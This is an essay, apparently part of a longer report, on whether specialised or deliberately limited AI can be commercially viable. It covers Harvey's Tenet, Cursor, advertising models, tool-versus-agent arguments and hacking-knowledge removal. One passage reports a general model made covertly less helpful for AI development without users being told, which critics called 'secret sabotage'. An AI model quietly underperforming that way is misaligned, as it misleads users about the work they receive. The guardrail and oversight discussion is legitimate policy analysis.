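Harvey began with a general model. Its founders had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from tenants and landlords, and lawyers said they would have sent 86 of the answers to a client unedited, according to OpenAI's *Harvey*. For research into past cases, Harvey tried fine-tuning existing models and having them look up cases, but neither worked well enough. It then had OpenAI build a custom model with about 10 billion tokens of additional data, eventually covering all US case law. Lawyers preferred this model's answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete.

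In 2024, Harvey reported that its specialised models still outperformed every leading general model on BigLaw Bench, the company's own test of legal work. They produced 74 percent of what an expert lawyer's finished work would contain. Later that year, OpenAI's o1 beat the other general models, but Harvey found that it also scored below the specialised ones.

The lead lasted less than a year. Harvey (2025) reported that by May 2025, seven general models outperformed the system it had first tested. These models ran inside Harvey's software, which may have improved their results. By February 2026, the scores of general models without that software had risen from about 60 percent to about 90 percent, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

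Harvey responded by adding models from Anthropic and Google and choosing a model for each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, was good at drafting but did poorly at trial preparation because it reasoned poorly about rules such as hearsay. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, adds that using several suppliers makes the service more resilient.

### When the bill exceeded the revenue

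Renting general models then became very expensive. Harvey's direct cost of serving customers reportedly rose from about 50 cents per dollar of revenue at the start of 2026 to about $1.50 by June, which took its gross margin from about 50 percent to about minus 50 percent. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ*, attributes the margin figures to an anonymous source quoted by Bloomberg, and Harvey has not confirmed them.

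Customers were using the product far more. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) reports a fourteenfold rise in the text Harvey processed. Revenue grew much more slowly, from an annual rate of $190 million in January to more than $350 million in August (Dina, 2026, *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*). If the rate was $300 million in June, Harvey's costs would have risen nearly fivefold, from $95 million a year to $450 million. The average cost per token would have fallen by about two thirds, but total costs would still have grown faster than revenue.

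In June, then, Harvey may have been paying its model suppliers more than it collected from its customers, with its investors covering the difference. Money counted as investment in narrow AI can thus become revenue for the developers of general models.

### Tenet

In August 2026 Harvey introduced Tenet, its own legal model. Harvey built it by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each assignment included a short request from a partner, a file of documents to search and a checklist for grading the result. According to Harvey, the training used about 150 Nvidia chips for two months. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost about $1.1 million.

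On Harvey's test of long legal assignments, Tenet met every item on the checklist for nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, which implies that Tenet completed about 19 percent of the tasks and Kimi K3 about 10 percent. Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet, puts the cost per task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for Kimi K3. That works out to about $31 per completed task for Tenet and $56 for Kimi K3, though a lawyer would still have to check which of Tenet's tasks were complete.

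Tenet's scores hardly improved on tests of legal knowledge. On the hard questions in one test of professional reasoning in law and finance, its score rose from 36.0 to 36.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. It seems to have learned how to carry out assignments, while its knowledge of the law came from Moonshot's broad training. Some of Harvey's advantage also comes from its software, which raised the unmodified Kimi K3's score on another test from 58.8 to 67.5 percent.

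Narrower training saved more money. Harvey trained GLM-5.2, another open model, to fill in tables from as many as 10,000 documents. The trained model's citations scored 12.1 points higher than those of the best competing model, and it cost about a tenth as much per table cell. A smaller model trained on one firm's simulated files cut the cost of searching them by 90 percent.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey's gross margin turned positive after Tenet's launch. Tenet probably wasn't the only reason. Harvey called it a research preview and said it still needed more computing power to bring this work into production. The company was also reportedly developing new prices for customers, and it sends tasks to the cheapest model that can do them well, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn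 valuation*.

Under the break-even rule, even a small saving would justify the training for a customer with so much similar work. If Tenet cost $10 million in all, including staff and expert data, cutting a $450 million yearly bill by just over 2 percent would recover that cost within a year.

Harvey cofounder Winston Weinberg said in a post that by September the company had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and 3,000 customers (quoted in Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). The company still uses Anthropic's Opus for its hardest tasks.

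### Cursor and the medical start-ups

Cursor, a programming tool, has followed a similar path in a larger market. It grew by reselling models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its run-rate revenue passed $2 billion in early 2026, according to Bloomberg. TechCrunch reported in April that Cursor's gross margin had only recently gone from negative to slightly positive, helped by its own models.

Those models build on other companies' work. Cursor made Composer 2, released in March 2026, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code and then having it practise programming tasks in Cursor's own software. The company said about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model had gone into the original Kimi model and the rest into Cursor's training. Starting from Kimi meant Cursor didn't have to teach a model language and general knowledge from scratch.

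Cursor also has a much narrower model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from which suggestions people accepted. A general model would be too slow and expensive for this job, and Cursor does the job so often that a dedicated model pays for itself within days.

Less is public about the main medical start-ups. Abridge, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes, had contracts worth about $117 million a year in early 2025, according to press reports. Darth Sahara reports that the company is now developing a clinical model from Nvidia's open weights. OpenEvidence, a medical search service that is free for doctors and earns money from advertising, had passed $100 million in yearly revenue by January 2026. It describes its system as a set of specialised medical models, but it is hard to say which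 kind of counterexample it is without knowing what those models started from. Neither company publishes its margins.

Cost is one reason for these companies to train their own models, and the risk that a supplier will cut them off is another. Anthropic stopped supplying the programming tool Windsurf while developing Claude Code. In September 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI ended its contract with Cursor, citing earlier breaches of its terms by Elon Musk's businesses. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that OpenAI has invested in Harvey, and Tenet is meant to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product.

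A start-up that switches from Claude to its own version of Kimi still depends on general-purpose AI, but it stops paying Anthropic and may pay Moonshot nothing. Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told Bloomberg that having one's own model may often give only an imitation of independence. The lost payments matter more to the feedback argument than this dependence does, because downloading an open model, like using a distilled copy, doesn't necessarily help finance the next model.

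Moonshot has started to close this gap. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026). A company that sells a finished legal product may fall outside that rule, but Harvey also wants to help law firms build their own models, which might bring it under the rule.

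### Businesses built on specialised models

The table covers five businesses whose main product depends on a specialised model. The figures are for 2025 and come from company accounts, except those for ElevenLabs, which is private.

| Business | What the model does | Revenue | Profit or loss | Recent expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertising | Predicts which advert a person will respond to | $196 billion | $83 billion operating profit for all of Meta | General-purpose models, developed separately |
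| AppLovin | Matches adverts to users of mobile apps | $5.5 billion | $3.3 billion net profit | Online shops as advertisers |
| Mobileye | Helps drivers steer, brake and avoid collisions | $1.9 billion | about $0.4 billion net loss | Humanoid robots, through an acquisition |
| Waymo | Drives taxis | Part of the $1.5 billion at Alphabet's "Other Bets" | Part of a $7.5 billion operating loss | More cities |
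| ElevenLabs | Produces speech | $330 million run-rate at the end of the year | Profitable, by Forbes's estimate | Music and conversational agents |

Meta and AppLovin are clearly profitable. Mobileye's loss is mostly an accounting charge from Intel's 2017 purchase of the company, and its operations bring in cash. Waymo is growing but depends on investors. ElevenLabs appears to be growing quickly and making money, though Forbes's figure is an outside estimate.

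Meta is by far the largest case. Its ranking models learn from what billions of people click on and buy. In 2025 Meta said that a new model had increased the purchases and other responses advertisers want by about 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook. If revenue rose by 4 percent as a result, Meta would take in nearly $8 billion more a year. However, most of Meta's profit comes from owning the apps where people see the adverts, so a company with the same model and no audience would earn very little.

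Meta also spends some of this money on general-purpose AI, so the world's most profitable narrow AI is helping to fund general systems, even though its success supposedly shows that they are unnecessary. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new effort to build highly capable general models.

AppLovin is a clearer counterexample. It sold its mobile games business in 2025 to concentrate on advertising, and it is now extending its service from game advertisers to online shops. Its addressable market is growing, but its model still does the same kind of work. AppLovin also has a feedback loop that doesn't require a more general system. More advertisers bring more data about what people buy, and that data improves ad matching, which attracts more advertisers.

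The other three show why a company's expansion is weak evidence of a push toward general systems. Mobileye can use separate models for its robots and cars, so the company may broaden without either model becoming more general. ElevenLabs is more ambiguous because its move beyond speech gave customers a reason to buy general-purpose AI. Its conversational agents need a language model to decide what to say, and customers can choose one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Waymo's driving system remains narrow, but in February 2026 the company described a training simulator that runs on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes.

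### Growth and margins across software companies

The investment bank KeyBanc Capital Markets compared a broader group of software companies in November 2026. EconoTimes' *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins* gives these medians for 2025 from the bank's survey. EBITDA margin is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, as a share of revenue.

| | AI is the main product | AI added to broader software |
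|---|---|---|
| Growth in recurring revenue | 34% | 22% |
| EBITDA margin | −12% | −1% |
| Recurring revenue per employee | $117,000 | $201,000 |

Companies still developing AI for customers grew by only 9 percent. The benchmark results are therefore consistent with the common view that AI products sell quickly but cost a lot to provide. Forty-four percent of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets so far in 2026, most often because they used more tokens than forecast. Even so, Harvey's reported margin in June was far from typical. Companies that spent more than 5 percent of revenue on AI had a median gross margin of 66 percent, compared with 78 percent for those spending less than 2 percent.

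The reported results aren't divided by type of model, so they can't show whether specialised models are profitable. A company with its own speech model and one that resells Claude would both count as AI-first. The category also includes both products for one industry and products for all of them. The results don't show that selling AI causes faster growth either, because AI-first companies are probably younger and smaller on average, and small companies often grow faster whatever they sell.

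A more useful survey would ask each company how much it pays for other firms' models and how much it spends on training its own. If companies with specialised models had higher margins than others of the same size and growth rate, that would be good evidence that specialised models can support a business without general ones.

### What protects the survivors

Private data protects a specialised business best when the data record outcomes. AppLovin learns whether an advert led to a purchase, and Cursor learns whether a programmer kept an edit. A general model can't get this information from the internet. *Private Tech Trailblazers* (Knight, 2026) describes similar companies, in fields from robotics to trucking, that combine AI with proprietary data and hardware.

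Harvey has less of this protection than might be expected from its business. It trained Tenet on synthetic data, public legal documents and work by paid experts, all of which a competitor could presumably obtain. It used no customer data. Law firms' files could protect it better, but the firms own them and might take them to another supplier.

Speed and cost protect specialised products that make huge numbers of small decisions from competition by general models. An advertising system has to choose among many candidates in a fraction of a second, and most adverts earn very little per view. If a general model cost a tenth of a cent per advert assessed and each view earned one cent, assessing just ten candidates would use up all the revenue. The model would then be useless for the job even if it chose better adverts.

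In cars, equipment and responsibility help protect specialized AI companies from competition by general models. Mobileye sells chips along with its software, and manufacturers design them into a vehicle years before it goes on sale. Waymo needs permits to carry passengers and has to answer for crashes in its driverless cars. A company with a better general model would still need a fleet and years of safety records. Mobileye can sell driver-assistance products before its systems are good enough to drive alone, because a person remains responsible for the car.

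Approval and liability requirements don't necessarily favour narrow models, however. They protect companies that have already met them, whether their models are narrow or general. A regulator might approve a medical product that runs on a general model, and a hospital might prefer to buy from a large company that can afford to pay damages.

Application companies without such protection face several pressures. Rike and Buchanan (2026) note in *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* that older software companies already hold their customers' records, and that coding agents make it cheaper for those customers to build software themselves. Artificial Lawyer points out that Harvey has one advantage over a model developer because it can send each task to the cheapest supplier, while Anthropic has a strong incentive to sell Claude.

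### The companies that failed

The businesses in this section are famous because they succeeded, so they make specialised AI look like a safer business than it is. Judging robotaxis by Waymo's valuation alone, for example, would overlook Cruise and Argo AI. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its robotaxi company, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. Argo AI, another driverless-car company, closed in 2022 despite backing from Ford and Volkswagen.

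Lovable, which builds software from plain-language descriptions, had more than $400 million in recurring revenue and 146 employees in March 2026. That is $2.74 million per employee, about 23 times the median for AI-first companies in the KeyBanc survey (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*).

Leaving out failed companies can greatly inflate an estimate of returns. Suppose 100 specialised start-ups raise $100 million each, 90 become worthless and the other ten reach $2 billion each. The survivors are worth $20 for every dollar they raised, but the whole group is worth only $2 per dollar. The bias noted earlier in Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's ranking could be that large.

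Companies that build general models also fail. Inflection AI raised more than $1.5 billion, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in 2024, and the company turned to selling AI to businesses. A fair comparison of general and single-field AI companies would track all of them from their first investment, including those that changed direction or sold for a low price.

### Whether these cases refute the loop

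AppLovin and Meta's advertising business show that narrow AI can earn enough to support continued investment, which refutes one version of the market argument. AppLovin keeps about 60% of its revenue as net profit, while the leading sellers of general models spend more than they earn. A developer can also benefit from a feedback loop without building a general system.

But the argument requires only that general systems open new markets and that those markets attract more investment in general systems. That could happen while a narrow business like AppLovin earns billions from adverts, just as companies kept selling pocket calculators while the market for general-purpose computer chips grew. Most of the single-field products described here also depend on general models, even where their makers have stopped paying for the most expensive ones.

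Investors have backed both specialized and general AI companies, but far more of the value is in the general ones. AI labs account for about 55 percent of the AI 100's total value, according to Buchanan (2026), in *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined*. The labs may include some specialists, since the ranking labels ElevenLabs a foundation-model company, but Anthropic and OpenAI make up nearly all of the group's value.

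Harvey's change of models would weaken the argument more if it became common. Most of the legal knowledge in Harvey's product came from a general model, and Harvey can now use much of it without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. If Cursor, Abridge and thousands of smaller companies do the same, spending on AI could keep growing while the developers of the best general models receive a shrinking share. Harvey still uses Opus for its hardest work, which suggests that these developers can still charge for being ahead. How much they can charge depends on how quickly open models catch up.

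## Whether deliberately limited systems can survive commercially

The makers of a deliberately limited system restrict its breadth, autonomy or knowledge, usually for safety, even though some customers would pay for the unrestricted version. AppLovin's advertising model, by contrast, is narrow because the company's business needs nothing broader.

Developers lose different revenue depending on how they restrict a system. If they limit its breadth, they can't sell it in fields outside its own. If they limit its autonomy, they can still sell it in every field, but it is worth less to customers, who still have to pay people to supervise it. If they limit its hazardous knowledge, such as how to break into computers, they lose sales to people who need that knowledge for honest work, including security testers.

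A limited system could cover its costs without stopping other companies from building unrestricted ones. For example, a firm could do well selling medical software that never acts without a doctor's approval while a competitor builds a general agent for everything else, and the firm's success would do little to address concerns about general agents.

### Tools and agents

An AI system with little autonomy is often called a tool. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea in the early 2010s using Google Maps as an example. Both tools and agents work out which action would best achieve a goal, but an agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the result to a person, who decides what to do.

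The best-known case against tool AIs is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern. Its economic argument is that a person who approves each step becomes the slowest part of the process, so the more the AI improves, the more customers gain from removing that person.

Suppose a job takes ten hours. An AI system can do nine of them, and a person spends the tenth checking the result.

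| Speed of the AI compared with a person | Time with the check | Time without the check | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 hours | 54 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 1.1 hours | 5 minutes | 12 times |

A delay like this would make a system useless for high-frequency trading, one of Gwern's examples. In most office work, the cost of the check matters more. Suppose a job used to cost $500 in labour, and a worker earning $50 an hour now spends one hour checking the AI's output. The job now costs $50 plus the price of the AI. A tool that saves customers almost 90 percent could be very profitable for its seller. But an agent that needs no check would save them another $50 at the same price, so the tool can be cheaper than human labour and still lose customers to the agent.

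The check is worth keeping if it catches enough mistakes. If one job in 100 contains an error that would cost the customer $10,000, a reliable check saves $100 per job and costs $50. If the AI improves until only one job in 1,000 contains such an error, the check saves only $10 per job, and the customer will want to drop it. Similarly, in chess, a person working with a program could for years beat the program alone, but Gwern says that from about 2007 such teams increasingly lost through the person's mistakes.

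Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and which outside sources to consult. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. As Gwern acknowledges, this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. It also leaves out any harm the agent does while learning.

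Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A developer can let a model make those choices and still require a person's approval before it sends an email or moves money. The intelligence argument is therefore stronger against limits on how a system learns than against limits on what it may do once a customer is using it.

### Services, tool AI and Scientist AI

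Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", described in the first section, mainly limit what each system is trying to do. A service may have extensive knowledge, but it has a bounded task, a deadline and a budget. Drexler argued that such services could together do anything a general agent could, including developing new services, so a general agent would offer customers little extra.

The main objection is that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, have made it wasteful to build each service from scratch. Suppose a service costs $1 billion to build separately, while a foundation model costs $10 billion plus $10 million for each service adapted from it. Ten services cost about $10 billion either way. A hundred cost $100 billion separately but only $11 billion through the foundation model.

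Drexler has since conceded that language models may make general agents easier to build than he expected. He also points out that developers mostly adapt these models to focused roles, as his report predicted. Both sides may be right, in which case limited services can survive, but as customers that help pay for general models, which is roughly Harvey's position.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes restricting only the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A general assistant that waits for approval would qualify as "Tool AI", and so would a self-driving car that can't do anything else. Restricting only the combination would cost much less revenue than restricting breadth alone, and Aguirre expects it to leave room for "an enormous AI and AI hardware industry". The physicist Max Tegmark also favours controllable tools, which he thinks could bring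 great advances in health care, climate and development. Aguirre doesn't expect market forces alone to steer development toward tools, so he wants governments to impose the limits.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The design would limit the system's autonomy but not its breadth, since it could cover every science.

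One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that another system's planned action will do harm and block the action if the chance is too high. Demand for guardrails should rise as agents spread, so Scientist AI could cover its costs without outperforming agents. However, its success would make agents safer to sell, rather than replacing them.

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue for limiting the range of tasks an AI system can do. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, so a huge model that only recommends videos counts as specialised. Their strongest arguments concern security. A general model needs varied data from across the web, where private or malicious material is hard to spot. A specialised component is easier to test, and its owner can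 give it only the access it needs. A translation system, for instance, does not need to open the user's files or use the webcam.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that there is a statistical case for generality. Stein's paradox shows that combining the data on three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the total expected error, compared with estimating each quantity separately. But they argue that learning from everything at once takes more computing power and lets one poisoned source corrupt the whole system.

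Another argument that limited systems can survive rests on Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, under which a weaker producer is still worth employing at the task where its disadvantage is smallest. This holds because the stronger producer's time is limited. But a company can run more copies of a general model, so the argument applies to a weaker specialised system only while computing power is scarce.

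### RAND's two economies

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much growth an economy would give up by using AI only to assist people. In "Tool World", AI helps researchers but never replaces a worker. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job at least as well as the average person, and companies can create more of them by buying computing power. Output in the two worlds is:

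Tool World: capital^0.35 × (technology × people)^0.65

Agent World: capital^0.35 × (technology × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

Here ω is the number of workers one agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. AI tools raise each researcher's output by 10 to 90 percent, while one agent can do the work of up to 20 researchers.

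Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain numbers.

| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World therefore grew 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World on average and 2.6 points faster at the median. By 2045 its output was 3.55 times Tool World's on average, but a few runs with explosive growth account for much of that gap. At the median growth rates, its output would be only about 1.65 times as large. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

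Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma set up the model. The workforce in Tool World can grow only as fast as the population, while agents can multiply. Tools also raise output only by speeding up research, so an accountant who does twice as much work with an AI tool adds nothing directly to output. Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of autonomous AI, so agents never cause a disaster.

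Sytsma's comparison also conflates breadth with autonomy. Sytsma describes Tool World as having narrow systems and Agent World as having AGI, but the formulas differ only in whether AI can replace people. Neither world fits a general assistant whose user approves every step, or Waymo's car, which is narrow but replaces a driver. The 3.8 points therefore can't be used to estimate how much would be lost by limiting breadth.

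Sytsma also calculated that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety were worth more than 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's yearly output, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. That threshold isn't high, since avoiding a roughly 12 to 28 percent chance of a disaster that cost ten years' output would meet it. However, the figure covers only the period to 2045, and the economic cost of staying in Tool World could keep growing after that.

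An economy's gain is also different from a developer's profit. In a $30 trillion economy, an extra 3.8 percent of growth is worth $1.14 trillion in the first year, but competition between developers could pass nearly all of it to customers through lower prices. A company that sold 10 million doctors and engineers a $2,000 yearly subscription would take in $20 billion a year whether the economy grew by 2 percent or 6. RAND's result therefore matters more to governments than to companies, because a government that forbids agents gives up the whole difference in growth, while a company that declines to build them gives up only what it could have collected.

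### Removing knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Chinese company whose models Harvey and Cursor adapted, tried removing hazardous knowledge in October 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found the model getting steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later training. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release for download, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

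Moonshot then tested the model on recently discovered flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, including Moonshot's score for a rival open model.

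| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement in the hacking score, or about a sixth. Most of the hacking skill apparently came from learning to program well. Transfer between related skills helps make models general, but it also makes a single skill hard to remove. Lowering the hacking score much further might require removing ordinary programming material too, and many customers pay for programming ability.

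As for other abilities, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent. Only a score for the uncut version would show whether the cuts made the model worse at programming, but it remained competitive. The effect on sales is harder to judge because customers could not choose an uncut version.

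Moonshot's limit seems commercially survivable, but it did little to make dangerous hacking ability scarce, because anyone who wanted a better hacking model could use DeepSeek's. Moonshot said it only wanted to keep a freely available model from going beyond what AI could already do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. It also argued that open models help people who defend software.

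### Selling a restricted version of Claude Mythos

Anthropic controlled access to hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their software. In June it released two products built on the same model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, but certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model are sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies.

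According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. As long as the filters work and nobody steals the model, the restriction therefore withholds nearly all of the new model's gain in hacking, compared with a sixth in Moonshot's case. It also lets Anthropic sell the hazardous skills to vetted customers. Moonshot can't do this because it has no control over who uses a model that people download.

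According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic charges about twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, and half as much as for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Fable 5's safeguards activate in less than 5 percent of cases. If every session brought in the same amount and customers refused to pay for the affected ones, Anthropic would lose less than 5 percent of its Fable revenue. The real loss is probably smaller, because Opus 4.8 still answers many of these requests.

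However, these limits mostly affect a few customers. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, reports that most biology and chemistry questions go to the weaker model, and that the filters sometimes catch harmless ones. A law firm might never notice, but a drug company could end up paying for a model it seldom gets to use, and move all its work elsewhere, including work the filters don't affect.

Customers seem to tolerate limits better when they can see them. Anthropic also made Fable 5 less useful for building advanced AI models, without telling users when this was happening. This limit caused the most anger, although Anthropic estimated that it would affect only 0.03 percent of developers. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected that small companies now train AI models too. Ready runs a travel app with its own ranking model, and would be unable to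 tell whether a bad answer came from a hard problem, a mistake by the model or a hidden restriction. *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026) reports that critics called the restriction "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch.

Neither restriction has obviously hurt Anthropic's overall revenue. Its run-rate more than tripled between mid-February and late May, even though the company kept its best model from most customers for the last part of that period. Growth slowed after Fable 5 went on sale, whereas it would have sped up if withholding the model had been the main limit on revenue. Too much else changed over the summer for these figures to show whether the restrictions reduced revenue.

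They also provide little evidence about stricter limits. Fable 5 is still a very general model that can work for long periods without supervision. Its success shows that a company can prosper while restricting its model in a few dangerous fields, but not that it could do so with a narrow system or one that needs constant approval.

Anthropic's caution did not hold back its rivals for long either. By mid-July, about five weeks after Fable 5's launch, Fortune reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to Fable 5's level. K3 remained well behind the leading American models at hacking, so the restricted skill spread more slowly than general ability. But according to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that open models trailed by only four to seven months. A US official also accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs. If true, selling even the restricted version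 helped a competitor catch up.

### What could make limits pay

Some buyers will pay for limits because they bear the cost of mistakes themselves. The check in the ten-hour job was worth $100 to a customer who faced a one percent chance of losing $10,000. A hospital or bank may face larger losses. A system with a fixed list of tasks is also easier to test and insure, because its past record is a good guide to its next job. The record of an agent that can attempt anything is less informative, because its next job may be unlike any it has done before.

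Buyers won't pay to prevent harm that falls on other people. Suppose dropping the $50 check causes one extra accident in every 1,000 jobs, and each accident costs a stranger $100,000. The expected harm is $100 per job, but the unchecked agent is still $50 cheaper for the customer. If the law makes the developer pay for the harm, the developer has to charge $100 more for the agent, and the checked tool becomes $50 cheaper. Aguirre proposes strict liability, which applies even if the developer wasn't careless, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Makers of more limited systems would have a "safe harbor" from it.

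Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

Approval rules can help or harm specialised systems, depending on how governments write them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than models that claim general abilities. They compare this to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an eye surgeon. But requiring separate approval in every field wouldn't necessarily favour specialists. If each approval cost $5 million, a company selling in ten fields would pay $50 million, which Anthropic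 takes in about every six hours. A start-up in one field might struggle to find $5 million. Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem by making the requirements stricter for more dangerous systems and lighter for specialised ones.

Governments and charities can also pay for limited systems directly. Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. Anthropic has raised more than 4,000 times as much. Public money could close some of this gap and keep a useful limited system running even if it didn't sell much. But it wouldn't reduce the profits companies could make by building unrestricted agents.

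If the law stops every company from selling unchecked agents, those agents can't undercut limited tools. Aguirre's main proposal is a hard cap on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He thinks governments could enforce it because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which could have the limits built in. A cap would also weaken the link between investment and capability, because developers who reached it could no longer turn extra money into more computing power. It is a blunt way to limit generality, though, since better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap.

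Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

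These proposals would reduce the returns to the most advanced systems, which are mostly general, but none of them limits breadth as such. Their effect would depend on whether they reached all the main competitors. A frontier model loses half its share of programming use on OpenRouter in about nine weeks, so a three-month wait for approval would be ruinous for a developer that waited alone. If every developer had to wait, their ranking would stay much the same. Timing is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the recent pace METR's time horizon would grow about 32-fold in that time.

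### How governments ended the trade in CFCs

Governments have sometimes restrained a profitable technology worldwide. In the 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. These gases damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and rich countries ended nearly all of it by 1996. Poorer countries followed by 2010, with help from an international fund.

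Several conditions made this possible. Scientists had measured the damage and could explain its cause. A few large chemical companies made most of the gases. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join was expensive. Producers could also sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits for years but supported an international one in 1986, when it could expect to sell replacement chemicals to the same customers.

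Some of these conditions apply to AI. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and the United States and China each fear falling behind if they stop. Cheating would also be harder to detect after training, because no instrument could find a downloaded model running on someone's own machines. By contrast, when factories in eastern China secretly resumed making one CFC in the 2010s, scientists found the gas in the air and traced it.

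General agents, the product that governments would restrict, also have no equally good substitute. A refrigerator that uses a different gas keeps food just as cold, so manufacturers lost little by switching. Limited AI could replace general agents in some work, such as reading scans or driving taxis. But if a tool needs a person's approval, employers still have to pay that person, and the largest estimates of AI's market assume that employers will stop paying people to do the work.
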